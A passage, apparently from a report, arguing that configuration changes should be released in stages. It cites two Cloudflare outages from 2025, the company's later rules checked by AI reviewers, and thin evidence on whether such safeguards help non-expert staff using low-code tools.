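Two outages at Cloudflare are the best evidence that configuration changes should be released in stages. The company already released software gradually, starting with its own employees, and could reverse a bad release automatically. It had no such process for configuration changes, which reached its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that one such change disrupted traffic for over two hours on 18 November 2025. Another, on 5 December, took down 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

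By May 2026, Cloudflare had made gradual release the default for these changes. It had also turned its experts' advice into rules of the form "If you need X, use Y", and AI reviewers check every team's code against them. Cloudflare claims that the rules would have stopped the changes behind both outages. This is plausible, but the company wrote the rules after it knew what had gone wrong, and it hasn't published failure rates from before and after it adopted them. The people using this system are also engineers, so it may not work as well for non-experts.

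The evidence for people without that training is weaker. Nazário and colleagues report that ready-made hosting platforms simplify settings for non-technical staff, but that companies can struggle to customise security on them or to leave them. Akbar, Rafi and Khan (2026), in *Low-Code Paradox in DevOps*, interviewed 12 IT professionals about tools for building software with very little code. They recommend separate test environments and controlled releases for such projects, but didn't measure whether either reduces faults.

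Nobody seems to have tested whether staged verification or an expert's template helps non-experts deploy safer systems. A trial could give half the managers a template with fixed limits and the other half a model and no template, then have engineers attack the resulting systems. For now, the case for staged verification rests on the arithmetic, incidents like Grigorev's, and the experience of companies with far more expertise than a clinic.
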